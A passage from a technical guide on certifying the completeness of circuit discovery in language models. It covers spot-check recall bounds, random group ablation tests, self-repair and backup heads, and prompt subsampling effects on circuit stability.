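The 3,000 clean checks covered only 7.5% of the remainder, so they could easily have missed a few dozen components. That is why the figure is only 61%, even though the checks take 1.5 million runs, or about 21 hours. The best single guess is still that nothing is missing, but Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample with no relevant items can give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

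The clean result also gives a limit that doesn't depend on the chosen threshold. Suppose the largest exact effect among the 3,000 spot-checks is 0.04. Then, at 95% confidence, at most 38 components in the remainder have effects above 0.04. If 39 or more did, the sample would have had to miss the top 39 in the remainder, which has a less than 5% chance of happening. The analyst doesn't need to choose the 0.04 in advance, because the same limit applies to whatever the largest sampled effect turns out to be.

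However, neither statement limits how large the missed effects are. The 38 components could all have effects just above the threshold, or one of them could be the most important component in the model. A clean spot-check therefore can't certify captured effect mass without a separate limit on how large any single effect can be.

### The rule of three

A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. If a share $p$ of the remainder is important and each check is independent, the chance of $n$ clean checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

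$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. With 3,000 clean checks, $p$ is at most about 0.1%, or 39.8 of the 39,800 components.

Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets the analyst choose the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the exact limit for 3,000 clean checks rises from 38 to 58.

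The rule of three doesn't account for the fraction of the remainder that the analyst has checked, but the hypergeometric formula does. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to explain why this fraction can matter. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, that is much better evidence of a city without burglaries than the same report from 10%. After 37,810 clean checks, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of three missed components, while the exact limit is zero. The two limits are close only when the sample is a small part of the remainder.

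### When a spot-check finds something

If the analyst finds $k$ important components among the $n$ spot-checks, the limit is the largest $m$ for which finding $k$ or fewer still has a probability of at least 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{m}{j}\binom{N-m}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}} \ge 0.05.$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound does the same with the binomial distribution, which treats the checks as independent. It finds the largest share $p$ that is consistent with the result, and the analyst multiplies this by $N$. Most statistical software includes it. For 3,000 spot-checks in the running example, the limits are:

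| Important components found | Exact limit | Clopper–Pearson limit | Recall of the verified list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 39.7 | at least 61% |
| 1 | 61 | 62.9 | at least 49% |
| 2 | 81 | 83.5 | at least 42% |

Each missed component found raises the upper limit by 20 or more, because each check represents about 13 components. Finding two suggests about 27 missed components in total. The upper limit is 81 because the random sample may have included unusually few of them.

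The limit of 81 includes the two components the analyst just found. The analyst now knows of 62 important components, and at most 79 others remain unfound. The search and the spot-checks together therefore have a recall of at least 62/141, or 44%.

Finding a missed component can also help explain why the method missed it. If both components turned out to be attention keys with saturated weights, for example, the analyst would probably apply the QK fix and rank everything again. But the same 3,000 checks couldn't certify the new list. Because the analyst chose the new method to catch those two components, the old sample would give a biased estimate of what the new list misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat a sample as design data once it has been opened, and require a fresh one for the new certificate.

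The analyst can avoid this by naming several list lengths in advance, such as the top 200, 1,000 and 5,000 by attribution score. One random sample from outside the top 200 can serve for all three. The analyst sets a target, such as at most 40 missed components, then tests the lists from longest to shortest, stops at the first failure, and keeps the shortest list that passed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that each test can use the full 5% error rate, with no correction for making three tests. A shorter list can't miss fewer components than a longer one, so the procedure goes wrong only if the longest list that doesn't meet the target passes its test by luck.

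Doing the spot-checks first can save many hours of verification, because they help the analyst find out whether the longer list is necessary. Exact patching on the 500 prompt pairs takes about 35 hours for 5,000 components, compared with less than an hour and a half for 200.

### How many checks a given recall takes

To certify that fewer than $m$ components are missing, a clean check needs about

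$$n = N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/m}\right)$$

components. For a recall of 90%, the 60 known components allow at most six missed ones, because 60/66 is 91% and 60/67 is just under 90%. The check therefore has to rule out seven, which takes 13,900 components. (The rule of three would ask for about 17,000.)

| Certified recall | Missed components allowed | Clean checks needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
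| 61% | 38 | 3,000 | 21 hours |
| 80% | 15 | 6,800 | 2.0 days |
| 90% | 6 | 13,900 | 4.0 days |
| 95% | 3 | 21,000 | 6.1 days |
| 100% | 0 | 37,810 | 10.9 days |

The sample in the last row is 95% of the remainder because a random sample must include 95% of the components to have a 95% chance of catching a single missing one. The analyst might as well patch the rest too, which would take another 14 hours and make a statistical estimate unnecessary.

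These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the checks find no missed components. Suppose the search really missed five components, so its recall is 92%. Then 13,900 spot-checks have about a 12% chance of finding none of them, so the analyst will usually fail to certify a recall of at least 90%, even though the true recall is higher. If the checks find one of the five, the upper limit on missed components is 11, including that one. The analyst then knows of 61 important components, with at most ten others, so the certified recall is 86%.

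The certificate requires so many checks mainly because important components are so rare. If the verified list had contained 600 important components instead of 60, a recall of 90% would have allowed 66 missed ones, and about 1,740 clean checks would have been enough. Lowering the threshold for importance can also reduce the number of checks, because more components then qualify. But the certificate would then cover recall of the larger set, and the missed components it allowed could be the ones with the largest effects.

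Choosing which components to check more cleverly still leaves many to examine. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number of checks for any method that examines items one at a time, even if it uses earlier results to choose the next item. Suppose the method is valid wherever the missed items are and, when there are none, almost always certifies that there are fewer than $m$. Then, when there are none, it has to examine at least about $0.95N/m$ excluded items on average. For $m = 7$, this is 5,400 components. The simple random check uses 13,900, so the theorem leaves room to improve on it by at most a factor of about 2.6. An analyst who wants to do much better has to patch several components in one run or make assumptions about where the missed ones are.

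### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem when they must find every relevant document in a large collection for a court case. Software selects the documents likely to be relevant, and people read those. They also read a random sample of the rejected documents to check what the software missed. The share of rejected documents that are relevant is called elusion. The software corresponds to attribution patching, and reading a document corresponds to exact patching. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe their hypergeometric limit as a version of the elusion argument for a collection of fixed size.

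In their worked example, the software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the other 70,000 and find nothing relevant, so at 97.5% confidence the software missed at most 853 relevant sentences. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, which implies that at least 4,983 of the selected sentences are relevant. Recall is therefore at least 85%, at a joint confidence of 95%.

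Three hundred clean checks certified a recall of 85% there, while 3,000 certify only 61% in the running example, which has far fewer relevant items. The limit of 853 missed sentences is small compared with the 4,983 found, but the limit of 38 missed components is more than half of the 60 found.

Recall can therefore be poor even when elusion is low. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among legal reviewers on samples of 2,399 documents, which are large enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. In the running example, 2 percentage points of the remainder would be 796 components, or 13 times as many as the search found. A sample of 2,399 with no important components would limit the number missed to 48, far fewer than this margin suggests, but the certified recall would still be only 55%. Reporting the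 same result as "at most 0.12% of the remainder is important" would sound far more reassuring.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likelier

Uniform sampling is inefficient if the analyst has a good idea where the missed components are. Suppose again that the reliability score flags 15,920 components in the remainder and leaves 23,880 unflagged. The analyst spot-checks 2,250 flagged components and 750 unflagged ones. A missed component then has a 14.1% chance of being checked if it is flagged and a 3.1% chance if it isn't, compared with 7.5% under uniform sampling.

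If each missed component has a 90% chance of being in the flagged group, its overall chance of selection is

$$0.9 \times 14.1\% + 0.1 \times 3.1\% = 13.0\%.$$

This is nearly twice as high as with uniform sampling. A clean result now gives an upper bound of 21 missed components instead of 38, and a certified recall of 74% instead of 61%.

What the analyst risks depends on how the guess is wrong:

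| Where the missed components are | Limit after a clean result | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the flagged group | 21 | 74% |
| Spread evenly over the remainder | 38 | 61% |
| All in the unflagged group | 93 | 39% |

If the flags are worthless and the missed components are spread evenly, the analyst does as well as with uniform sampling. The overall chance of selection is still 7.5%, because the analyst checks the same number of components. The analyst does worse if the missed components are mostly unflagged, which is a real possibility on a new architecture. For example, the reliability score uses derivatives, which can be small when a patch makes a later layer switch experts.

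Without an assumption about location, a certificate has to use the worst case, 93. The limit of 21 is valid only if the 90% assumption is also included in the certificate. Evidence for that assumption would usually come from another model, so the assumption may not hold on this one.

Heavier sampling therefore weakens the unconditional guarantee after a clean result, but it can still be better if the analyst expects to find missed components. If there are 20 missed components and 18 are flagged, the weighted sample contains 2.6 of the 20 on average and the uniform sample contains 1.5. The extra examples can help the analyst identify the cause of the errors.

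When the checks do find missed components, the analyst can calculate a limit for each group and add the two. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend this method, with the 5% error rate divided between the groups. The total is valid regardless of which group the missed components are in, but dividing the error rate makes it more cautious. If the checks found nothing in either group, the limits at 97.5% confidence would be 24 and 115, which add up to 139 instead of 93.

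### Whether each check gets the right answer

All these limits assume that every spot-check correctly classifies its component as important or not. In the running example, each check uses all 500 prompt pairs, so it measures the component's average effect on those pairs exactly, apart from rounding. Using fewer pairs per check would save computation but would put some components on the wrong side of the threshold. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same concern about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

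A spot-check may fail to recognise an important component. If the checks are independent and the minimum chance of recognition is known, the analyst can correct for this by dividing the Clopper–Pearson limit by that chance, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do. If every important component has at least an 80% chance of being recognised when checked, the limit after 3,000 clean checks rises from 39.7 to 49.7, so at most 49 components were missed.

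The opposite mistake, classifying an unimportant component as important, is harmless in the remainder because it only raises the limit. On the verified list, it inflates the recall. If ten of the 60 components on the list weren't really important, the recall certified by 3,000 clean checks would fall from 61% to 50/88, or 57%. The analyst should therefore remeasure any component close to the threshold at higher precision, whether it is on the list or in the sample.

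## Patching random groups of components together

Single spot-checks take so many runs because each one gives information about only one component. Kramár and colleagues proposed a test in which each run gives some information about every component. The analyst corrupts a random group of components, measures the change in the metric, and repeats this with many different groups. If a component matters, the metric should change more on average in runs that corrupt it than in runs that don't.

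In the running example, this test could rule out any missed component in about an hour and twenty minutes, while 3,000 clean spot-checks took 21 hours and as many as 38 missed components could remain. But unlike spot-checks, this test assumes that the effect of corrupting a group is close to the sum of its members' separate effects.

### The difference between two averages

Each run of the test goes as follows.

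1. Draw a prompt pair at random.
2. Put each component in the group with a small probability $q$, independently of the others.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, overwrite the activation of every component in the group with its corrupted value, and record the change in the metric.

The estimated effect of component $i$ is

$$\hat\Delta_i = \bar G_i^{+} - \bar G_i^{-},$$

where $\bar G_i^{+}$ is the average change over the runs that corrupted component $i$, and $\bar G_i^{-}$ is the average over the other runs. The computer doesn't have to store the groups. For each component it keeps two sets of running totals, one for each kind of run: the number of runs, the sum of the changes and the sum of their squares.

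Suppose the analyst does 100,000 runs on the remaining 39,800 components, with $q = 0.01$. A typical group contains about 398 components, and each component is in about 1,000 groups. If the logit difference changes by −0.26 on average when a component is in the group and by −0.20 when it isn't, its estimated effect is −0.06. The other members of the groups contribute about the same amount to both averages, so subtracting one average from the other removes most of their contribution, and what remains of it is noise.

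If the effects are additive and there is only one prompt pair, the standard error of each estimate after $m$ runs is about $\sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2 / m}$, whatever the value of $q$. If the squared effects in the remainder add up to 25, the standard error is 0.016. If the groups also included the 60 important components on the verified list, each with an effect of 1, the sum would be 85 and the standard error 0.029. It is therefore better to leave the verified list out of the groups.

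A larger $q$ doesn't reduce this noise. It mainly puts more corrupted components in each run, which gives them more opportunity to interact. This probably explains why Kramár and colleagues got consistently worse results with larger values and settled on 0.01 and 0.03. But if $q$ is very small, each component is in few groups and rounding errors matter more.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, also from 2024, describes a similar method called COAR. It ablates random subsets of components too, but fits a linear regression to the results. The regression can account for the other members of each group instead of treating them as noise. However, an ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are components.

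### From an estimate to an upper bound

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero. Here the analyst wants to rule out a large effect, so the hypothesis to reject is that the component's effect is at least some threshold $\theta$. Kramár and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of runs are equally variable. The test statistic is

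$$t_i = \frac{\theta - |\hat\Delta_i|}{\text{SE}_i}, \qquad \text{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of runs with and without the component, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the changes in those runs. The p-value is the probability that a t-distributed variable exceeds $t_i$, with degrees of freedom

$$\nu_i = \frac{\left(s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_+^4}{n_+^2(n_+-1)} + \dfrac{s_-^4}{n_-^2(n_--1)}}.$$

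If both standard deviations are 0.50 in the example, the standard error is 0.0159. For a threshold of 0.10, $t_i$ is (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.0159 = 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.006, so the analyst can reject an effect of 0.10 or more for this component.

Anyone who implements the test from the paper should correct one line of the pseudocode. It calculates the standard deviation as $\sqrt{(Q - \bar G^2)/(n-1)}$, where $Q$ is the sum of the squared changes. This leaves out a factor of $n$. The correct formula is

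$$s = \sqrt{\frac{Q - n\bar G^2}{n-1}}.$$

The paper's appendix supports this reading, because it divides $s$ by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard error of an average, which is right only if $s$ is an ordinary standard deviation. For 1,000 runs with an average of −0.26 and a true standard deviation of 0.50, the printed formula gives 0.56. If the average were −2, it would give 2.06. Overstating the standard deviation loosens the final bound, so the mistake leads to unnecessary runs but doesn't create false confidence.

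The last step is to find the lowest threshold that the analyst can reject for every component in the remainder. (The appendix says "largest" here, but any high enough threshold can be rejected, so the main text's "lowest" is right.) Kramár and colleagues find it by binary search. Rearranging the test statistic gives the same answer directly. At 95% confidence, it is

$$U = \max_i \left(|\hat\Delta_i| + t_{0.95,\,\nu_i}\,\text{SE}_i\right),$$

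where $t_{0.95,\nu_i}$ is the 95th percentile of the t-distribution, about 1.65 here.

Testing 39,800 components at once would normally require a correction, because some p-values will be low by chance. This test doesn't need one, because the analyst claims success only if every p-value is below 5%. If a component in the remainder has an effect of at least $\theta$, a claim of success would be false, but that component's p-value will be below 5% at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 39,799 p-values to be low as well can't make a false claim more likely. The largest p-value is therefore a valid p-value for the whole remainder, even if the individual tests are correlated.

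The price of this protection is a cautious bound. Even if every component in the remainder had an effect of zero, the largest of 39,800 estimates would typically be about 4.3 standard errors from zero, or 0.068. The bound would then be:

| Confidence | Upper bound on any effect in the remainder |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.089 |
| 95% | 0.094 |
| 99% | 0.105 |
| 99.9% | 0.117 |

If the threshold for an important component is 0.10, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the search missed none. Requiring higher confidence raises the bound only slightly, because most of the bound comes from the largest chance error. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs.

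If one component has an unusually large estimate, the analyst can patch it exactly and add it to the verified list. The analyst then needs new runs to certify the remaining components, as with spot-checks.

### The published bounds

Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP* scores and calculated upper bounds for the rest at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. They plotted the bounds, which fall as the number of runs grows, but gave no table of values. On a single prompt pair, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed component after reasonably few runs. On a distribution of prompt pairs, there was no large missed component, and the bound kept falling as they added runs.

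The group test saves much more computation on a distribution of prompt pairs than on a single pair. For one pair, the analyst in the running example could exactly patch all 40,000 components in 40,000 runs, fewer than the 100,000 that the group test needs. For 500 pairs, exact patching takes 20 million runs. The group test still takes roughly 100,000, because each run draws its own prompt pair, so the test averages over components and prompts at the same time. Differences between prompts add some noise, so the number of runs needed won't be exactly the same.

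Kramár and colleagues use a name-completion distribution of 120 prompt pairs built from six names. Exactly patching 1,024 components on every pair takes 122,880 runs. Kramár and colleagues found that the group test on a distribution took substantially less computation than patching every component individually.

A search found no later paper that runs this test on a new architecture or criticises it directly. Later work mostly uses other parts of the same paper. For example, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* cites AtP* as a method that targets specific failure modes of attribution patching. *Certified Circuits* (2026) produces certificates from random masks, but the masks delete examples from the dataset, so the certificates cover a circuit's stability when the data change. The published evidence for the group test therefore comes from its inventors, who ran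 it on standard transformers.

### When effects don't add up

The interaction between two components is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \Delta_{\{i,j\}} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j.$$

Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, the average value of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Delta_i] = \Delta_i + q\sum_{j \ne i}\sigma_{ij}.$$

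Whether or not effects are additive, the group test estimates the effect of corrupting component $i$ when a random 1% of the other components are already corrupted. Additivity lets the analyst treat the result as the exact effect, which is the effect of corrupting component $i$ alone.

A small $q$ doesn't guarantee a small bias, because each component has 39,799 possible partners. Suppose a component's exact effect is −0.15, and every additional corrupted component reduces the size of that effect by 0.0002 on average. Corrupting 398 others would reduce it by about 0.08, so the group test's estimate would be about −0.07. The bound of 0.094 could then be false no matter how many runs were done.

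Interactions of this kind are common when components work in sequence, because corrupting an early component reduces the effect of later ones. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the interactions in 36 pairs of heads from the name-completion mechanism of GPT-2 small. Each pair consisted of a head that suppresses the repeated name and an earlier head that supplies it with information. In all 36 pairs, each head had a smaller effect when the other was corrupted. The interactions ranged from 0.004 to 0.503 logits.

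Large groups can violate additivity badly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, corrupting all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads helped the model when the circuit was intact and pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was corrupted. These groups are much larger than a random 1% of a model, and one of them contains the entire known mechanism, so the result doesn't show that additivity fails as badly in the group test.

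Evidence from other models also suggests that the joint effect of several components often differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions between attention heads and feedforward layers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examined a biological model by removing internal features three at a time. In 94.1% of 5,000 measurements, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. It was about equal in 5.8% and larger in seven cases. The features in most triplets came from the same biological pathway, so randomly grouped components might overlap less.

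A new architecture can make the problem worse. In a mixture-of-experts model, corrupting 400 components at once will probably cause more expert switches than corrupting one. The analyst should therefore test additivity on the new model, and there are two inexpensive ways to do so:

- **Repeat some runs with half the value of $q$.** According to the formula above, this halves the bias. If a component's estimate changes by more than the noise can explain, interactions matter.
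- **Include the important components in a separate set of runs.** Their exact effects are already known. If their group estimates average only 70% of those effects, the bound for the remainder is probably too low as well.

Neither check is conclusive. In particular, the important components may interact more, or less, than the components in the remainder do.

The t-test also assumes that the averages have roughly normal errors. Kramár and colleagues say their data looked approximately normal and unskewed, but that a bootstrap might be more reliable. Averages over 1,000 runs per component are usually close to normal even if single runs aren't, but averages over 20 may not be. The 99.9% bound is the most sensitive to this because it depends on the far tail of the distribution. Occasional broken runs can also distort the results. With 1,000 runs per component, a single run that changes the logit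 difference by −20 moves the estimates for about 400 components by 0.02.

### Components that back each other up

When a component is removed, later components sometimes compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer made another contribute more. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3.

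Self-repair can make a group test misleadingly reassuring. Suppose components A and B can each supply the right name, and the model needs only one of them:

| Corrupted | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0 |
| B alone | 0 |
| A and B | −2 |

With $q = 0.01$, only 1% of the groups that contain A also contain B. The test's estimates for A and B therefore each average 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02. The standard error is 0.0159 and chance alone produces estimates as large as 0.068, so neither component stands out. The bound would still be about 0.094, although the two components together have an effect of 2 logits.

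The bound is technically correct. Exact patching also gives A and B an effect of zero, so neither is a missed component under the certificate's definition. But components outside the verified list can still matter to the behaviour.

More runs would not easily reveal the pair. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026), which masks random attention heads, gives a formula for the number of runs needed to include every pair at least once. For the 39,800 components in the remainder, that number is about 235,000 at $q = 0.01$ and 95% confidence. But A and B might then be corrupted together only once, along with 400 other components, which would hardly be enough to identify them as the cause among about 800 million pairs.

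Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small, where three heads normally copy the right name to the output and eight others are known backups. Setting the outputs of the three main heads to zero reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

The type of corruption affects which heads look like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the main heads' activations with activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. One backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, but the effects of three others that earlier researchers had also labelled as backups hardly changed. An analyst should therefore test for self-repair with the same type of corruption used in the search.

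Researchers disagree about whether backups are dormant until something fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, gradient and individual effect in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a component that was already opposing the main one. This opposition weakens in proportion to the main signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved this way.

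If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many backups should have measurable effects in the intact model, and some would be large enough for the group test to detect. Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the eight backups weren't completely dormant, since together they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the main heads were removed and 1.68 afterwards. But a linear response doesn't make effects additive. If a component opposes the right answer in the intact model and supports it after another component fails, its effect still depends on the other component.

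A better way to find backups is to corrupt the known important components first and see which others become more important. Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect with and without the three main heads and ranked the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, although only four of the eight backups were in the top eight. Attribution patching did nearly as well when used the same way, ranking the backup higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% when they used only its scores from the intact model.

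In the running example, the analyst could corrupt the 60 important components and run attribution patching again in less than two minutes. Components whose scores rise sharply are candidates for exact patching in the same corrupted state. This would miss A and B because neither is on the verified list.

You can also search for damaging groups instead of drawing them at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses both random masks and masks that an optimiser adjusts to cause as much error as possible. An optimiser might find A and B together, but it uses gradients, so it could miss some of the components that attribution patching misses.

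### Group tests compared with single spot-checks

The two methods give different kinds of guarantee:

| | Random groups | Single spot-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the running example | 100,000 | 1.5 million |
| Computing time | 1 hour 20 minutes | 21 hours |
| Result at 95% confidence | No effect in the remainder is above 0.094 | At most 38 important components are in the remainder |
| Main assumptions | Effects are nearly additive and averages are roughly normal | The sample is random and each check classifies its component correctly |

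The group test limits the size of the largest miss, while the hypergeometric bound from spot-checks limits the number of misses. If the threshold for importance is 0.10, a size limit of 0.094 means there are no misses. If the threshold is 0.05, the same limit can't rule out misses or usefully limit their number.

Using both methods can provide a guarantee that neither gives alone. With a threshold of 0.05 and 3,000 clean spot-checks, there are at most 38 missed components, and the group test limits each one's effect to 0.094 logits. The absolute values of their individual effects therefore add up to at most 3.6 logits. This combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two limits behind it has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If effects aren't additive, the group test's limit can be too low, and the spot-checks will reveal this only if they happen to include a component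 whose exact effect exceeds that limit.

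## Choosing and subsampling prompts

So far, every spot-check in the running example has used all 500 prompt pairs. Using 20 pairs would make each check 25 times faster. But a component's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so an average over 20 pairs is only an estimate of the average over 500. The analyst needs to know how large the sampling error is and whether it matters for the claim in the certificate.

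### How much effects vary between prompts

Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of component $i$'s exact effect across prompt pairs. If the analyst draws $m$ of the $M$ available pairs at random, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{1 - \frac{m}{M}}.$$

The second square root applies only if the certificate is limited to the $M$ pairs, and it is zero when the analyst uses all of them. If the certificate covers the wider population the pairs came from, the formula omits that factor. For a component with a standard deviation of 0.15, using 20 of the 500 pairs gives a standard error of about 0.033. Using all 500 gives a standard error of zero for those pairs and about 0.007 for the wider population.

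Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small. They calculated exact effects for the edges between components, one prompt pair at a time, on the name-completion and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation was often about half the size of the average effect. At that level, it takes 25 prompts to bring the standard error down to 10% of the average.

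Relative to their averages, the attribution patching scores for the same edges varied more than the exact effects. Their standard deviation often exceeded their average, so the same relative precision would take more than 100 prompts. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the approximation adds noise to the natural variation. However, the attribution scores were generally less spread out than the exact effects in absolute terms, and their relative variation was larger because their averages had shrunk more than their spread. This could happen if the gradient is close to zero on some prompts and accurate on others.

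Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it can't remove an error that recurs on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors are common within a task.

### Absolute values before or after averaging

Kramár and colleagues average exact effects before taking absolute values, but take absolute values first for attribution scores, so positive and negative effects cancel only in the exact averages. The order makes no difference if a component's effects all have the same sign. Otherwise, it also changes how sampling noise affects the result. Suppose a component's effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the analyst takes absolute values first, the result will be about 0.40 however many prompts they use. If they average first, the result shrinks towards zero as they add prompts, typically to about 0.09 with 20 prompts and 0.02 with 500.

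Small samples therefore make unimportant components look important. On 20 prompts, this component would have about a 37% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.10. The analyst should save the signed effect for every prompt pair so they can calculate both versions and their standard errors without rerunning the model.

### Circuits found on resampled prompts

Sampling noise can change which components a search selects. Méloux and colleagues tested this with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original prompts with replacement. They created 100 datasets for each combination of model and task and searched for a circuit on each one using EAP-IG, a variant of attribution patching for edges that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

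They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average hides large differences:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
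| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only the circuit for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets this criterion.

These figures probably exaggerate how unstable the individual effects are. A circuit search has to include or exclude each edge, so a tiny change in score can move an edge across the cut-off. Some of the circuits were also very small. On the name task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the search settings. Two circuits of six edges have a Jaccard index of 0.71 if they differ by one edge each and 0.50 if they differ by two. The Llama circuits on this task also matched the full model poorly, giving a different answer on about two thirds of the prompts.

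A search that selects the top 200 components has the same problem at its cut-off. In the running example, the analyst can repeatedly resample the 500 pairs, recalculate the average attribution scores and see which components enter or leave the top 200. This takes no further model runs if they saved the scores for each pair. Components that reach the top 200 in only some of the resamples are good candidates for exact patching.

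### When prompts come from different templates

Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, such as "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave the [object] to". If a model handles two templates differently, which components are important will depend on how many prompts come from each.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes much of the variation in circuits between paraphrased prompts to templates. Wu and colleagues ran circuit discovery separately on each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the subject–verb agreement templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits on the name and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. However, they scored the edges with gradients, so some of the differences could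 be approximation errors that vary by template.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by tracing what causes each attention head to attend where it does. The study used name-completion prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording. The distinction that mattered in a familiar model therefore may not matter in a new one.

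A component can be important in several templates for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found a head that copies the right name to the output in both groups of circuits, but receives very different signals from earlier heads in each. Its importance might hardly change between templates even if the importance of the heads that feed it changes a lot.

Rewording doesn't always matter this much. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for prompts that ask a model to rate text. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction had a 74.9% overlap in edges. Circuits found on two halves of the original data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling the data did.

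Even prompts with identical wording can involve different components. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. For each group, Sun ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by their effects, then calculated Spearman's coefficient between the rankings. The groups formed about five clusters, within which the coefficients were at least 0.6. Problems with the longer number first were in a different cluster from those with it second, and in some cases swapping the lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

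An analyst can make the same comparison with attribution scores by averaging them within each template and correlating the averages. The correlation will mostly reflect small effects, so it's also worth checking how much the templates' top 200 components overlap. Two templates whose top components are very different probably need separate certificates.

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the model continues a repeated sequence of words. They varied how common the words were and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models. They used ACDC, which uses exact patching to decide whether to remove each edge, one at a time, so gradient errors can't explain the differences between the circuits.

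In the largest model, circuits found on different samples of equally common words had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.385, slightly higher than the 0.366 for circuits found on words of different frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range and tested them on the other ranges. The edges improved accuracy on those ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

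The best explanation is that several edges can do the same job, and small differences in the data determine which of them ACDC keeps. Exact patching of single components is less vulnerable to this because the analyst measures each component in the intact model, so the order of testing doesn't matter. But low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that a model uses a different mechanism on each set of prompts.

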